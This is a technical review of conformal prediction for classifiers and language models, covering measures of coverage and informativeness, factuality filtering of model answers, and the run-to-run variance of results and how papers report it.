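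### Accuracy as a measure of good decisions

In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) question whether accuracy is the right measure. A doctor may reasonably diagnose melanoma because it is the most likely explanation of a photograph, but the patient may turn out to have psoriasis. Scoring the diagnosis as an error ignores what the doctor could have known. Accuracy also treats all errors as equally serious, although missing a melanoma is much worse than ordering an unnecessary test.

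Their other objection is that a prediction set does not indicate which of its labels is more likely. A calibrated probability lets people weigh how likely an outcome is against how bad it would be, but the best way to use a prediction set is undefined unless the user adopts a further rule, such as preparing for the worst case. People may also mistake the coverage for the probability that the set they are shown contains the right answer. The first trial by Cresswell and colleagues encouraged this mistake. In the emotion task, the screen read "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of", followed by the labels in the set, although the 92% was only an average over all sets.

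*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) argues that conformal methods have had limited practical impact because prediction sets are almost never the end goal. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) derives the best decision rule and prediction sets together, for a user who wants to limit expected loss in the worst case the coverage guarantee allows.

The experiments also leave out much of how professionals work. Participants came from an online recruitment site, and the tasks required no specialist training. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) points out that in existing studies a person sees one set and then gives a final answer, whereas a doctor might order a test and then ask for a new set.

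## Tests on language models

A language model that answers multiple-choice questions can be treated as an ordinary classifier, as in the test of SOCOP on exam questions, so all three measures apply as usual. Free text is harder because nobody can list and score every possible answer. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) avoid this problem by starting with the model's own answer and removing doubtful statements until the rest are all correct with a chosen probability.

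### Removing doubtful statements

A language model splits each answer into separate statements, and each statement gets a confidence score. For the calibration set, people mark which statements are false. Each calibration answer is then assigned the highest confidence of any of its false statements, or zero if all are true. These numbers replace the calibration scores in setting the threshold, and a new answer includes only the statements whose confidence is above it.

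Suppose nine calibration answers give 0, 0, 0.31, 0.42, 0.55, 0.63, 0.70, 0.78 and 0.93. The threshold is 0.70 at α = 0.3, 0.78 at α = 0.2 and 0.93 at α = 0.1. A model then makes five statements about the Eiffel Tower:

| Statement | Confidence | α = 0.3 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It stands in Paris (true) | 0.97 | kept | kept | kept |
| It opened in 1889 (true) | 0.90 | kept | kept | removed |
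| It is made of steel (false) | 0.74 | kept | removed | removed |
| It is about 330 metres tall (true) | 0.66 | removed | removed | removed |
| It was the world's tallest structure until 1950 (false) | 0.35 | removed | removed | removed |
| Share of statements kept | | 60% | 40% | 20% |

The filtered answer is fully correct when its most confident false statement, here at 0.74, is at or below the threshold. The usual ranking argument gives the probability that this happens. But the model is more confident in the false statement about the steel than in the true one about the height, so any threshold that removes the first also removes the second. At α = 0.05 the threshold is infinite, so every statement is removed.

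Mohri and Hashimoto connect answers to prediction sets by treating an answer as the set of all more specific facts that would make it true. "Born in Kentucky" allows every town in Kentucky, and "born in Hodgenville, Kentucky" allows only one. Removing detail therefore enlarges the set. An empty answer corresponds to the set of all labels, so it always counts as correct, whereas an empty prediction set is always wrong.

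When a language model's answers are filtered to remove false statements, coverage is the share of answers with no false statement left. There are no singletons to count, so informativeness is measured by the share of statements kept. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) describes the quality of a filtered answer in the same way.

### How much text remains

Mohri and Hashimoto tested GPT-4, a model from 2023, on 50 prompts from each of three collections and checked the statements by hand. Their best practical confidence score was the number of times a statement recurred in five further answers to the same prompt. These are approximate results from their plots:

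| Prompts | Fully correct before filtering | Fully correct after filtering | Statements kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short biographies | 25% | 80% | half |
| Search-engine questions | 78% | 93% | three quarters |
| Mathematics problems | 75% | 90% | 90% |

At the 80% target, most biographies lost about half of their statements, so the average did not come from mixing complete answers with empty ones.

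*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) reports a larger loss on medical questions answered by GPT-3.5-Turbo, an even older model. At a 90% target, filtering with the same kind of confidence score kept 24% of statements on average, while filtering with a learned combination of four scores kept 39%.

They also reversed the procedure. The user chooses how much text to keep, and the method reports how likely the result is to be free of errors. With a goal of keeping at least 70% of statements, the reported probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and matched the actual rates well. For a question about the shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee would have removed nearly the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee kept nearly all of it. (GPT-3.5-Turbo also judged which statements the reference answers supported, so "correct" is less reliable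 here than in the hand-checked study.)

Tests on language models also show the trade-off between equal coverage and informativeness. With a single threshold, filtered biographies of obscure people contained errors more often than those of famous people. Cherian and colleagues evened out the error rates, but their method then kept fewer statements about obscure people and more about famous ones.

In a mathematical solution, later steps depend on earlier ones, so removing statements one at a time can leave a conclusion without its premises. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) filters connected groups of steps instead. It reached 90% factuality while keeping close to 80% of the statements.

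### Empty answers at high targets

The share of statements kept does not show whether the remaining text answers the question. At α = 0.2, the filtered answer about the Eiffel Tower is correct and keeps 40% of its statements, but it is useless to someone who asked how tall the tower is. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, therefore measured how often any text remained and how often it was enough to answer the question. They used models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5-nano and the Qwen3 family, and gave them reference material. At high targets, many answers became empty or too vague to help.

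Larger models did not reliably give better confidence scores. Small models trained to judge whether one text supports another did at least as well as language models asked for their confidence, and used less than a hundredth of the computation.

Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, provide figures for a newer model, GPT-6 Luna from 2026, alongside Llama 3.1 8B from 2024. Each model searched Wikipedia up to three times before answering. There were 60 questions from each of three collections, which the researchers divided into 30 for calibration and 30 for testing, 100 times over. The averages at a 95% target were:

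| Model | Questions | Answers with any text left | Statements kept | Fully supported, if any text left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | Needing several facts | 36% | 24% | 95% |
| | Search-engine | 17% | 11% | 89% |
| | Trivia | 51% | 43% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Needing several facts | 39% | 27% | 93% |
| | Search-engine | 21% | 12% | 91% |
| | Trivia | 60% | 39% | 95% |

Before filtering, 65% of GPT-6 Luna's answers to the search-engine questions were fully supported. After filtering, only 17% of its answers had any text left, so the filter completely deleted fully supported answers to at least 48% of the questions.

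The remaining answers were probably also less reliable than the last column suggests. With 30 calibration answers and a 95% target, the threshold is the highest of the 30 scores. A new answer's score exceeds it one time in 31, or 3.2%. Empty answers are never wrong, so all of these errors are among the 17% of answers with text left. About 19% of those answers should therefore contain an unsupported statement. The rate implied by the table is only 11% because the table gives every division equal weight, including those in which little text remained and none of it was wrong.

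The newer model did not keep more text than the older one, probably because both depended on the same confidence score. This score multiplies the search query's similarity to a passage by the passage's similarity to the statement. A statement with the wrong year can be almost as similar to a passage as one with the right year. Each model also checked its own statements against the evidence, so small differences between the two mean little.

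### Changes after calibration

With language models, exchangeability can fail in several ways, most obviously when the new questions come from a different subject than the calibration questions. Ordinary conformal sets then often miss the right answer more than the target allows. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this case.

A change of model can also push the share of fully correct answers below the target. Chen and colleagues found that this could happen, most of all in mathematics, when they calibrated the filter on statements written by GPT-4 and applied it to answers from Qwen3-4B. The share also fell sharply when they replaced some true statements in the test answers with plausible false ones. Adding the same proportion of false statements to the calibration set brought the share back to the target, but the filter then removed every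 statement from many more answers.

Coverage can fall well below its target even when the model and the kinds of questions stay the same between calibration and use. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed only the model's numerical precision and its temperature, the setting that controls how concentrated its probabilities are. They tested eight small models released between 2023 and 2025, with the hinge score and a 90% target. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions with up to ten options, they fixed one low-precision, low-temperature setting for use and varied the setting for calibration. Coverage was 90.2% when the two settings matched, but it averaged 63.9% and fell as low as 50.8% when they differed.

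For example, suppose three options have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and after calibration the set includes any option with a probability of at least 0.2. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, so the third option is no longer in the set.

Doula and Mühlhäuser report coverage in their main results and leave set size to the appendices. Coverage is the measure that matters here because the change that makes the sets miss the right answer also makes them smaller and can produce more singletons. Judged by set size or informativeness, the failure could look like an improvement. The effect varied between models and data sets, and some mismatches raised coverage instead. Using the largest threshold from all the settings restores the guarantee for each setting but also enlarges the sets.

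### Prediction sets from a debate between models

In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) applied conformal prediction to three models from 2025: Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 32B. The models debated each question for four rounds. In every round, each model gave a probability for every option after seeing a summary of the others' previous answers. The researchers averaged the three lists of probabilities and applied the hinge score, with a separate threshold for each subject and round. The system could act alone if the prediction set contained only one option, and larger sets went to a person.

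They tested eight subjects from MMLU-Pro, using half of the questions for calibration. Here are the results for four of them at a 95% target, with the first round before the arrow and the last after it:

| Subject | Coverage | Average set size | Questions with a singleton so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 94.5% → 94.5% | 1.26 → 1.01 | 74.9% → 98.2% |
| Physics | 95.1% → 94.2% | 2.09 → 1.27 | 47.8% → 87.2% |
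| Health | 96.3% → 95.6% | 3.73 → 4.13 | 20.3% → 34.2% |
| Law | 97.6% → 96.4% | 6.99 → 6.91 | 1.5% → 6.2% |

Coverage stayed close to the target, including when the researchers repeated the random split. The study reports coverage and set size for one procedure and informativeness for another. Its last column counts the questions that had a singleton set in any round so far, so the count can never fall. The study does not report the ordinary singleton rate for each later round.

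Based on the published counts of unanimous answers, an estimated 27% of the health sets were singletons in the last round, up from 20% in the first. The debate also made the average set larger, so the health results improved when judged by the share of singletons but worsened when judged by average set size.

Growing confidence explains both changes. As the models converge, one option dominates on most questions. But when they converge on a wrong answer, the right option's probability falls almost to zero, and the threshold has to become more lenient to cover enough of these cases. In health, an option needed a probability of 0.03 to enter the set in the first round and only 0.008 in the last. At a 99% target, the threshold became so lenient that sets for law questions grew to an average of 9.2 of the ten options.

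The models first disagreed on 1,963 of the 4,158 test questions, and 24% of those ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer. Including questions on which they had agreed from the start, the models were unanimously wrong on 586 questions. A prediction set with more than one option flagged 82% of these wrong answers, but also 32% of the unanimous answers that were right.

A much simpler rule, sending a question to a person whenever the top option's average probability was below 0.95, did almost as well. It caught 79% of the wrong unanimous answers and flagged only 27% of the right ones. Wang, Xie and colleagues acknowledge this, and see conformal prediction's advantages as the coverage guarantee and the list of options it gives the person.

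Stopping the debate at the first conformal set with a single answer gave more accurate answers than stopping at the first unanimous vote, but on fewer questions. In law, 90.0% of the answers that the single-answer rule gave before the last round were right, compared with 67.9% for unanimous votes. The single-answer rule settled only 6.2% of the law questions, while the unanimous vote settled 87.7%. The coverage guarantee does not extend to the single-answer rule, because the choice of round depends on the sets themselves.

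### Scores from a model's internal activations

The methods described so far score answers by the model's written output or its final probabilities. *Beyond Surface Statistics* instead uses the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes in each layer. The researchers sample many answers to each question, 50 for MMLU-Pro. At every layer, they measure how much more probable an answer becomes when the model is given the question than when it is not. They add up these gains over the layers, rescale the totals within each question, and weight the result equally with the answer's frequency in the sample.

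The main test used MMLU-Pro questions from one subject for calibration and from another for testing, with 100 random trials. The models were Qwen2.5 in three sizes and Llama 3.1 8B, all from 2024, and Vicuna 13B from 2023. Compared with SConU-Pro, an earlier method that relies on the models' outputs, the average results were:

| Method | Share of sets missing the right answer | Average set size |
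|---|---|---|
| SConU-Pro | 14.4% | 2.17 |
| Internal activations | 11.9% | 1.80 |

Both measures improved with the new score for all five models, so the smaller sets did not come from missing more answers. But the table with these results does not state the target error rate, so readers cannot tell from it whether the new score kept the promised coverage. An error rate of 11.9% would meet a target of 20% but miss one of 10%. The researchers do not claim a guarantee when the subject changes.

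They chose average set size as their main measure of efficiency because it is linked to uncertainty in bits, and the main results leave out the singleton rate. If no sets are empty, the new method's average of 1.80 allows a singleton rate anywhere from 20%, with two options in each remaining set, to 91%, with all ten options in each remaining set. SConU-Pro's average of 2.17 allows a rate from zero to 87%. The new method could therefore return fewer single answers than SConU-Pro despite its smaller sets, so reporting the singleton rate could change which method looks more useful.

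The advantage was smaller when the subject did not change. On medical exam questions, the average set size for Qwen2.5 7B fell only from 1.70 to 1.63. On questions about short passages, which take free-text answers, it fell from 2.42 to 2.09, while the error rate rose only slightly, from 22.3% to 22.6%.

Sampling also limits the coverage any such score can reach. If the right answer is missing from the samples for 15% of questions, no threshold can bring coverage above 85%. Drawing more samples can help. The method also needs the model's activations, which companies that offer their models only as a service do not usually provide.

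## How coverage and set size vary from run to run

Two runs of the same method rarely give the same figures. In each run, a researcher randomly divides the labelled examples into two parts, then calibrates the method on one and tests it on the other. With 30 questions in each part and a 95% target, as Rehman and Yeh used with GPT-6 Luna, coverage has a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points across runs, even when the method is working correctly. Coverage varies in the same way for every data set and classifier, so a researcher can calculate its spread in advance. Average set size follows no such general rule, but much of its variation comes from variation in coverage and can be estimated from it.

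### Coverage after the calibration set is drawn

Calibration fixes the threshold, and from then on the method has one true coverage: the share of all future inputs whose sets would contain the true label. If the calibration examples are independent draws from one distribution and no scores tie, its distribution across calibration sets follows from a short argument:

1. Replace each calibration score with its percentile, the share of all future examples whose true labels have a score no higher than it.
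2. These percentiles are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, because a randomly drawn example is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all examples.
3. The threshold is the k-th smallest calibration score, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. Its percentile is the true coverage, which is therefore the k-th smallest of n evenly spread random numbers.
4. The k-th smallest number is at or below some value t exactly when at least k of the n numbers are. Each one is with probability t, so the binomial formula for repeated coin tosses gives the answer.

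The k-th smallest of n such numbers follows a Beta distribution, written Beta(k, n+1−k). Its mean is k/(n+1), the coverage probability from the ranking argument. Its variance is

k(n+1−k) / ((n+1)²(n+2)) ≈ α(1−α)/(n+2).

For the nine photographs of animals at α = 0.2, k is 8. True coverage averages 80%, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. The probability that it is 70% or lower is 9 × 0.7⁸ × 0.3 + 0.7⁹ ≈ 0.20, so about one builder in five would get a method that misses the true label at least 30% of the time. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) reports that with 30 calibration examples and a 90% target, coverage falls below 85% with probability 0.15 and below 80% with probability 0.04.

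The result is older than conformal prediction. Hulsman (2022), in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, traces it to Wilks's 1941 work on tolerance intervals, which are ranges meant to contain a given share of a population. Hulsman also proves that ties between scores can only raise coverage.

Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration examples for most purposes, which typically keeps coverage between 88% and 92% when the target is 90%. Someone with fewer examples can run the method at a stricter error rate. The formula that Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues used gave a rate of about 5.2% for 500 examples and 90% certainty of at most 10% errors, but it is based on a crude inequality. Vovk also proved an exact binomial version, which allows a rate of about 8% and so gives smaller sets.

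### Noise from the test set

Nobody can observe true coverage directly. A researcher estimates it from m test examples, which adds the ordinary noise of counting successes in a finite sample. The measured coverage then follows a beta-binomial distribution, a binomial whose success rate is itself drawn from a Beta distribution. Its variance is the Beta variance multiplied by (n+1+m)/m. These are the standard deviations at α = 0.1, in percentage points:

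| Calibration examples | True coverage | Measured on 1,000 test examples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.96 | 3.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 1.34 |
| 10,000 | 0.30 | 0.99 |

With 100 calibration examples, nearly all the variation in measured coverage comes from real differences in coverage between runs, but with 10,000, nearly all of it is measurement noise, which a larger test set would reduce. The standard deviation is approximately √(α(1−α)(1/n + 1/m)), where α is the target error rate, n is the number of calibration examples and m is the number of test examples. The calibration and test sets therefore contribute equally to the variance when they are the same size.

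These figures help in judging a single run that looks surprising. In the second run of Vovk's spam experiment, the prediction sets missed the true label 6.9% of the time, against a target of 5%. With 999 calibration and 1,000 test messages, the standard deviation of the miss rate is 0.97 percentage points, so this run was about two standard deviations above the target, which is not very surprising for the worst of eight runs.

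### Set size and the slope of the curve

Relaxing the threshold raises both coverage and average set size. For a given classifier and score, each level of coverage therefore corresponds to one average set size, and the pairs form a curve. A calibration draw picks a point on this curve. If the curve is nearly straight around the target, then

standard deviation of average set size ≈ slope of the curve × standard deviation of coverage.

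With 1,000 calibration examples at α = 0.1, coverage has a standard deviation of 0.95 percentage points. If each additional point of coverage adds 0.5 labels to the average set, then average set size has a standard deviation of 0.95 × 0.5 ≈ 0.5 labels.

For the hinge score, if the classifier's probabilities are correct, the slope of average set size against coverage is 1 divided by the probability cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.02, the next labels to enter the sets each have about a 2% chance of being the true one, so raising coverage by one percentage point adds 0.01/0.02 = 0.5 labels to the average set. With a cut-off of 0.2, it would add only 0.05 labels, so the same variation in coverage would change the average set size a tenth as much.

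The margin score, which was unsteady on the plant images of Melki and colleagues, can have a much steeper curve. Suppose the next sets to grow are singletons that are right 70% of the time, and each one jumps straight to all 13 labels. Each jump adds 12 labels and 0.3 of coverage, so raising coverage by one percentage point adds 0.4 labels to the average set. With 1,000 labels instead of 13, it would add about 33.

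The curve also gets steeper at stricter targets. If a regression model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, then with 1,000 calibration examples:

| Target coverage | Average length | Standard deviation of coverage (points) | Extra length per point | Standard deviation of length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.29 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 99% | 5.15 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.22 |

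Coverage is three times steadier at the 99% target, but interval length varies more than twice as much.

Das, Yaghooti and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this rule for regression in *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction*, under assumptions about how smooth the error distribution is and how fast the model improves with more data. The variance of the interval length is approximately the Beta variance times the squared slope, plus a term for the variation between trained models.

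Because set size grows with coverage, a run that happens to cover too little also looks more efficient. In the example with a slope of 0.5, a run with a true coverage of 89% has sets half a label smaller than one with 90%. At small α it usually has more singletons too, so it looks better on both measures even though the method is no better. Comparing methods by their best run tends to favor such runs. To see how much of a difference in size comes from coverage, a researcher can rerun the method at nearby error rates, such as 9% and 11%, and estimate the slope. Using the same data splits for every method also helps, because an easy calibration set tends to lower all the thresholds together.

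A finite test set also adds noise to the average set size, and it adds more when the sets vary more in size. Method A's average would have no test noise because its sets were all the same size. Method B produced a mix of singletons and sets of four, so on 1,000 test inputs its average set size would have a standard deviation of about 0.05 labels, and its singleton rate would have a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points.

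### What each kind of repetition captures

Results can differ between runs because of the calibration examples, the test examples, the training of the classifier, or random numbers in the score, as in APS. Repeating an experiment reveals only the variation from whatever the researcher changes:

| What the researcher repeats | What varies |
|---|---|
| Prediction on the same inputs with new random numbers | Randomness in the score |
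| Testing on new examples with the same threshold | The test examples |
| Training on the same examples with a new random seed | The classifier, but only through chance events in training |
| Dividing one pool again into calibration and test parts | The threshold and the test examples, within the pool |
| Dividing all the data again and retraining | The classifier, the threshold and the test examples, within the data |
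| Collecting new data and starting again | Everything |

Interval stability measures what the first row describes. The fourth row is the most common in the studies described so far because it takes little compute. The classifier runs once on every example, and each new division only reshuffles the stored scores.

Coverage follows the same Beta distribution for every classifier, so retraining doesn't add to its spread. Retraining can change set size, though, because a better or worse classifier moves the whole curve of set size against coverage. A study that reuses one trained network can therefore show the full variation in coverage but miss a large part of the variation in set size.

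### Many divisions of one pool

When one pool is repeatedly divided in half, any two calibration sets share about half their examples. The average coverage must still come out close to the target, whatever the data.

Consider five examples with different scores. A researcher calibrates on three of them and tests on the other two, with α = 0.25, so the threshold is the highest of the three calibration scores. There are ten possible divisions:

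| Highest score in the calibration set | Number of divisions | Test examples covered |
|---|---|---|
| The highest of all five | 6 | 2 of 2 |
| The second highest | 3 | 1 of 2 |
| The third highest | 1 | 0 of 2 |

Over all ten divisions, the sets cover 15 of 20 test examples, or 75%. Only the order of the scores affects this result. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) proves more generally that the number of covered test examples follows the beta-binomial distribution whenever the examples are exchangeable. Shuffling makes the examples in any fixed pool exchangeable, even if the pool represents the wrong population.

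Randomly splitting a pool of winter and summer photographs into calibration and test sets puts both seasons in both sets, so average coverage settles at the target. Repeating the random split any number of times doesn't show how the method would do in summer after calibration on winter photographs alone. That can be checked by calibrating on one season and testing on the other.

Average coverage over many divisions is still a good check on the code. Angelopoulos and Bates, as well as Hulsman, calculate the variance of this average by dividing the variance of a single run by the number of runs. The formula assumes independent runs. It is correct for coverage even when the divisions share examples, provided no scores tie, because coverage depends only on the order of the scores and each shuffle randomly reassigns the ranks. For Vovk's eight runs, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.97/√8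 ≈ 0.34 points. The average error rate was 5.75%, or 2.2 standard deviations above the target. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in either direction about 3% of the time, so the result is unusual but weak evidence of a fault.

The same formula gives far too little uncertainty for average set size, which depends on the examples themselves and not just on their order. For example, suppose the set sizes for a pool of 2,000 inputs have a standard deviation of 2 labels. If, for simplicity, the threshold is fixed and each division tests on a random half of the pool, the average set size has a standard deviation of 0.045 labels across divisions. After 100 divisions, dividing by √100 gives an uncertainty of 0.0045 labels. But the average over divisions converges on the average of this pool, which differs from the average of the whole population by about 2/√2,000 ≈ 0.045 labels. The true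 uncertainty is therefore ten times the calculated one, and reducing it below 0.045 labels would take more data, however many divisions are run.

### Comparing methods by their distribution of coverage

Two methods can have the same average coverage even though the coverage of one varies much more from one data set to the next. Hatstatt, Zhu and Sudret therefore argue in *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) that researchers should compare the whole distribution of coverage. They study polynomials that approximate slow engineering simulations, where each training example takes a long time to compute. Because their test problems are known formulas, they could draw a new training set for each of 100 repetitions instead of repeatedly splitting one pool of data.

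With 200 training examples, they compared full conformal prediction with the jackknife+ and the bootstrap. The jackknife+, a relative of conformal prediction, retrains the model once for each left-out example. The bootstrap retrains the model on resampled data and uses the spread of its predictions as the interval. Full conformal prediction and the jackknife+ met their guarantees, but the bootstrap's coverage was well below the target on both test problems. The bootstrap's intervals were also narrower, so it would have looked like the most efficient method if judged by length alone.

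Hatstatt and his colleagues also asked how large a calibration set split conformal prediction would need for its coverage to vary as little as that of full conformal prediction. The answer was 200 examples on both problems. Split conformal prediction would therefore need 200 more simulations for calibration to match the steadiness that full conformal prediction got from its 200 training examples.

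This steadiness was found in experiments and does not hold in general. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a score for which full conformal prediction has zero coverage on new examples for a share of data sets close to α. At α = 0.1, average coverage can still be 90%, because the method covers nearly everything on the other data sets. The score is artificial, but it proves that the Beta distribution does not extend from split to full conformal prediction without further assumptions. Split conformal prediction avoids this failure because the score is fixed before calibration.

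Ramos and colleagues use the Beta distribution as a benchmark for data that are not independent draws from one distribution. They measure how far the actual distribution of coverage is from this benchmark using the Wasserstein distance, which is the area between the two cumulative curves. The gap between actual average coverage and k/(n+1) is at most this distance. They also distinguish the effects of a change in the new examples, which shifts each value of coverage to another (for example, from 90% to 84%), from those of dependence between calibration examples, which changes how much the threshold varies.

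Dependence could matter for the weed images, where many windows come from the same field photograph. In an extreme case, 1,000 calibration windows come from 100 photographs, ten from each, and windows from the same photograph have almost identical scores. The threshold at α = 0.1 is the 901st smallest score, which belongs to the 91st photograph when the photographs are ranked by score. True coverage on new photographs then varies as if there were only 100 calibration examples, with a standard deviation of 2.96 points instead of 0.95. Splitting the data by photograph would reveal this extra variation, which splitting the windows at random would hide.

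### How much data to use for calibration

A larger calibration set makes coverage and set size steadier, but it leaves fewer examples for training, and a worse model needs larger prediction sets. Many researchers split the data into equal halves. Das and colleagues show that the best split depends on how quickly the model learns, and that equal halves are not the best choice in general.

For linear regression, intervals are shortest on average when the training and calibration sets grow in proportion to each other. In simulations with five input variables, repeated 1,000 times, splitting the data roughly in half worked best at every sample size tested. Kernel regression, which predicts from nearby examples, learns more slowly when there are many input variables. With four input variables, the size of the training set should grow as the square of the size of the calibration set, so a larger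 share of the data should go to training as the data set grows.

The best way to split the data between training and calibration also depends on whether the user wants intervals that are short on average or intervals that are reliably close to the ideal length. If the user wants reliability, the variance of the threshold matters more, so more of the data should go to calibration. In linear regression, the training set then needs to grow only as the square root of the calibration set's size. These results show how the two sets should grow but don't give their exact sizes.

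To choose how many examples to use for training and how many for calibration, Das and colleagues try several splits on small subsets of the data and extrapolate. If the best split of 500 examples for kernel regression with four input variables uses 60% for training, their formula gives a training share of about 85% for 5,000 examples, which leaves roughly 750 for calibration. For linear regression, the training share would stay at 60%. Running these trials on examples kept out of the final calibration avoids tuning bias.

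## How published comparisons report means and variances

If a paper reports an average set size of "2.48 ± 0.05", the 0.05 could be the standard deviation across runs or the standard error of the mean. The standard deviation describes how much the results vary between runs, while the standard error describes the uncertainty of the average. With independent runs, the standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, so for 100 runs it is a tenth of the standard deviation.

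Someone who will calibrate a method once needs the standard deviation, while a researcher comparing how methods perform on average needs the standard error. Course notes from the University of Edinburgh recommend the standard deviation for showing how much a future fit will typically vary, and warn that papers are sometimes unclear about what their error bars show.

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, asks authors to explain their error bars in a checklist. Under the 2024 wording, which Recht (2025) quotes in *Standard error of what now*, authors should state which sources of variation the error bars capture, how they calculated them and on what assumptions, and whether the bars show standard deviations or standard errors. The NeurIPS (2026) template still provides for a checklist, which doesn't count toward the page limit.

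### Checking what ± means

Coverage offers a way to check such labels, because theory predicts its standard deviation. In the SOCOP study, Wang and colleagues averaged over 100 random divisions and called the figures after the ± sign "standard errors". Here are the predictions at their 95% target:

| Test | Examples in each of the calibration and test parts | Predicted standard deviation | Predicted standard error over 100 runs | Published figure |
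|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 20,000 | 0.0022 | 0.0002 | 0.002 |
| TissueMNIST | 15,000 | 0.0025 | 0.0003 | 0.003 |
| MMLU | 5,000 | 0.0044 | 0.0004 | 0.004 |

The published figures match the standard deviations in all three tests. A true standard error would have rounded to 0.000. The figures for average set size and non-singletons are presumably standard deviations too, since they appear in the same tables under the same label.

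Even a correctly labelled standard deviation can mislead if the runs fall into separate groups. With the ConvNeXt network on ImageNet, the share of RAPS sets with more than one label was 0.843 ± 0.234. One standard deviation above the mean is 1.077, but a share can't exceed 1. The figures would fit a mixture in which about three quarters of the runs had almost no single-label sets and the rest had about 60% single-label sets. A likely cause is that the researchers retuned RAPS in each run, so its penalty could switch between values. A plot of the individual runs would show whether they split into groups.

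Some papers report ± values without explaining what they represent. In *Missed opportunities in large scale comparison of QSAR and conformal prediction methods*, Krstajic (2019) criticised a 2019 study by Nicolas Bosc and colleagues on predicting whether chemical compounds act on biological targets. The study compared random forests, a standard type of classifier, with and without conformal prediction. Krstajic presumed that its ± values were standard errors, but found no explanation of them and no sample sizes. It was also unclear whether the values included the effect of the forests' randomness or of choosing a different calibration set.

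Krstajic also objected to how the study scored sets containing both labels, "active" and "inactive". The study counted such sets as correct in half of the comparisons. At 90% confidence, this scoring gave 0.86, compared with 0.43 when only correct single labels counted. The higher figure is coverage averaged over the two classes. The user chooses the coverage target in advance, so comparing this figure with an ordinary classifier's accuracy reveals little about which method predicts better.

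### Which results researchers repeat

Wang, Xie and colleagues based the main table of their debate study on one random split of each subject's questions. An appendix repeats the split 20 times but reports only coverage, whose standard deviation they could have calculated without any repetition. Theory does not give the spread of average set size or of the singleton rate, and the appendix does not report either, so both spreads remain unknown.

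On health questions, average set size rose from 3.73 to 4.13 labels during the debate, an increase of 0.40 that is smaller than the expected variation between runs. With 409 calibration questions and a 95% target, true coverage has a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. In the last round, raising coverage from 89.0% to 95.6% increased the average set from 1.38 labels to 4.13, or about 0.42 labels per point, so average set size should vary by about 0.45 labels from run to run. Because both rounds used the same questions, the increase may vary less than either average, but a single split of the data cannot show how much less.

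Twenty runs are also too few to measure a standard deviation precisely. At a 90% target, coverage in the last round had a standard deviation of 2.3 points in economics and 1.3 in chemistry. Most of this difference is probably noise, because theory predicts 2.1 and 1.8 points, and an estimate from 20 runs is typically off by about 16%. Wang, Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to the smaller number of economics questions.

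Coverage for economics averaged 88.7% at the 90% target, and the researchers describe all their averages as within 1.3 points of the target. The standard error over 20 runs is about 0.46 points, so the shortfall is about three standard errors, though it would be unremarkable in a single run. Chance would produce a gap that large in at least one of eight subjects only about 2% of the time, or somewhat more often if all four rounds are counted. Tied scores can't explain it, because ties only raise coverage. At the 95% target, economics averaged 94.7%, a shortfall that chance could easily produce. The result at the 90% target would justify checking the code, though it doesn't prove that anything went wrong.

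Melki and colleagues repeated the whole experiment on 1,000 shared divisions and plotted all three measures for each one. They describe the margin score's coverage as comparatively unstable. If no scores tie, theory predicts that coverage on these data will have a standard deviation of about 0.9 points for every score, so a visibly wider spread for margin needs an explanation. Many images may have had exactly the same score near the threshold, so small changes in the calibration set moved them all in or out together. The standard deviations weren't published, so readers can't tell how large the discrepancy was.

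The plots also show each score separately, so readers cannot see how two scores compared on the same split of the data. That comparison can matter more than the spread of either score.

### Comparing two methods run by run

Suppose a researcher tests two methods on the same five divisions and records the average set size each time:

| Run | Method C | Method D | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.10 | 2.00 | 0.10 |
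| 2 | 2.40 | 2.30 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 2.35 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 2.20 | 2.10 | 0.10 |
| Mean | 2.24 | 2.13 | 0.11 |
| Standard deviation | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.02 |

The first two columns alone show a difference of 0.11 between methods that each have a standard deviation of about 0.2. If the columns came from unrelated data splits, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.21²/5 + 0.19²/5) ≈ 0.13, which is larger than the difference itself.

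But Method D had smaller sets in every run. Both methods did well on the third division and badly on the fourth, and subtracting one result from the other removes this shared variation. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the average difference is 0.022/√5 = 0.01, and the average difference is 11 times that. For five runs, the usual t-test at the 5% level requires a ratio of about 2.8.

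The general formula is

variance of the difference = variance of C + variance of D − 2 × covariance of C and D.

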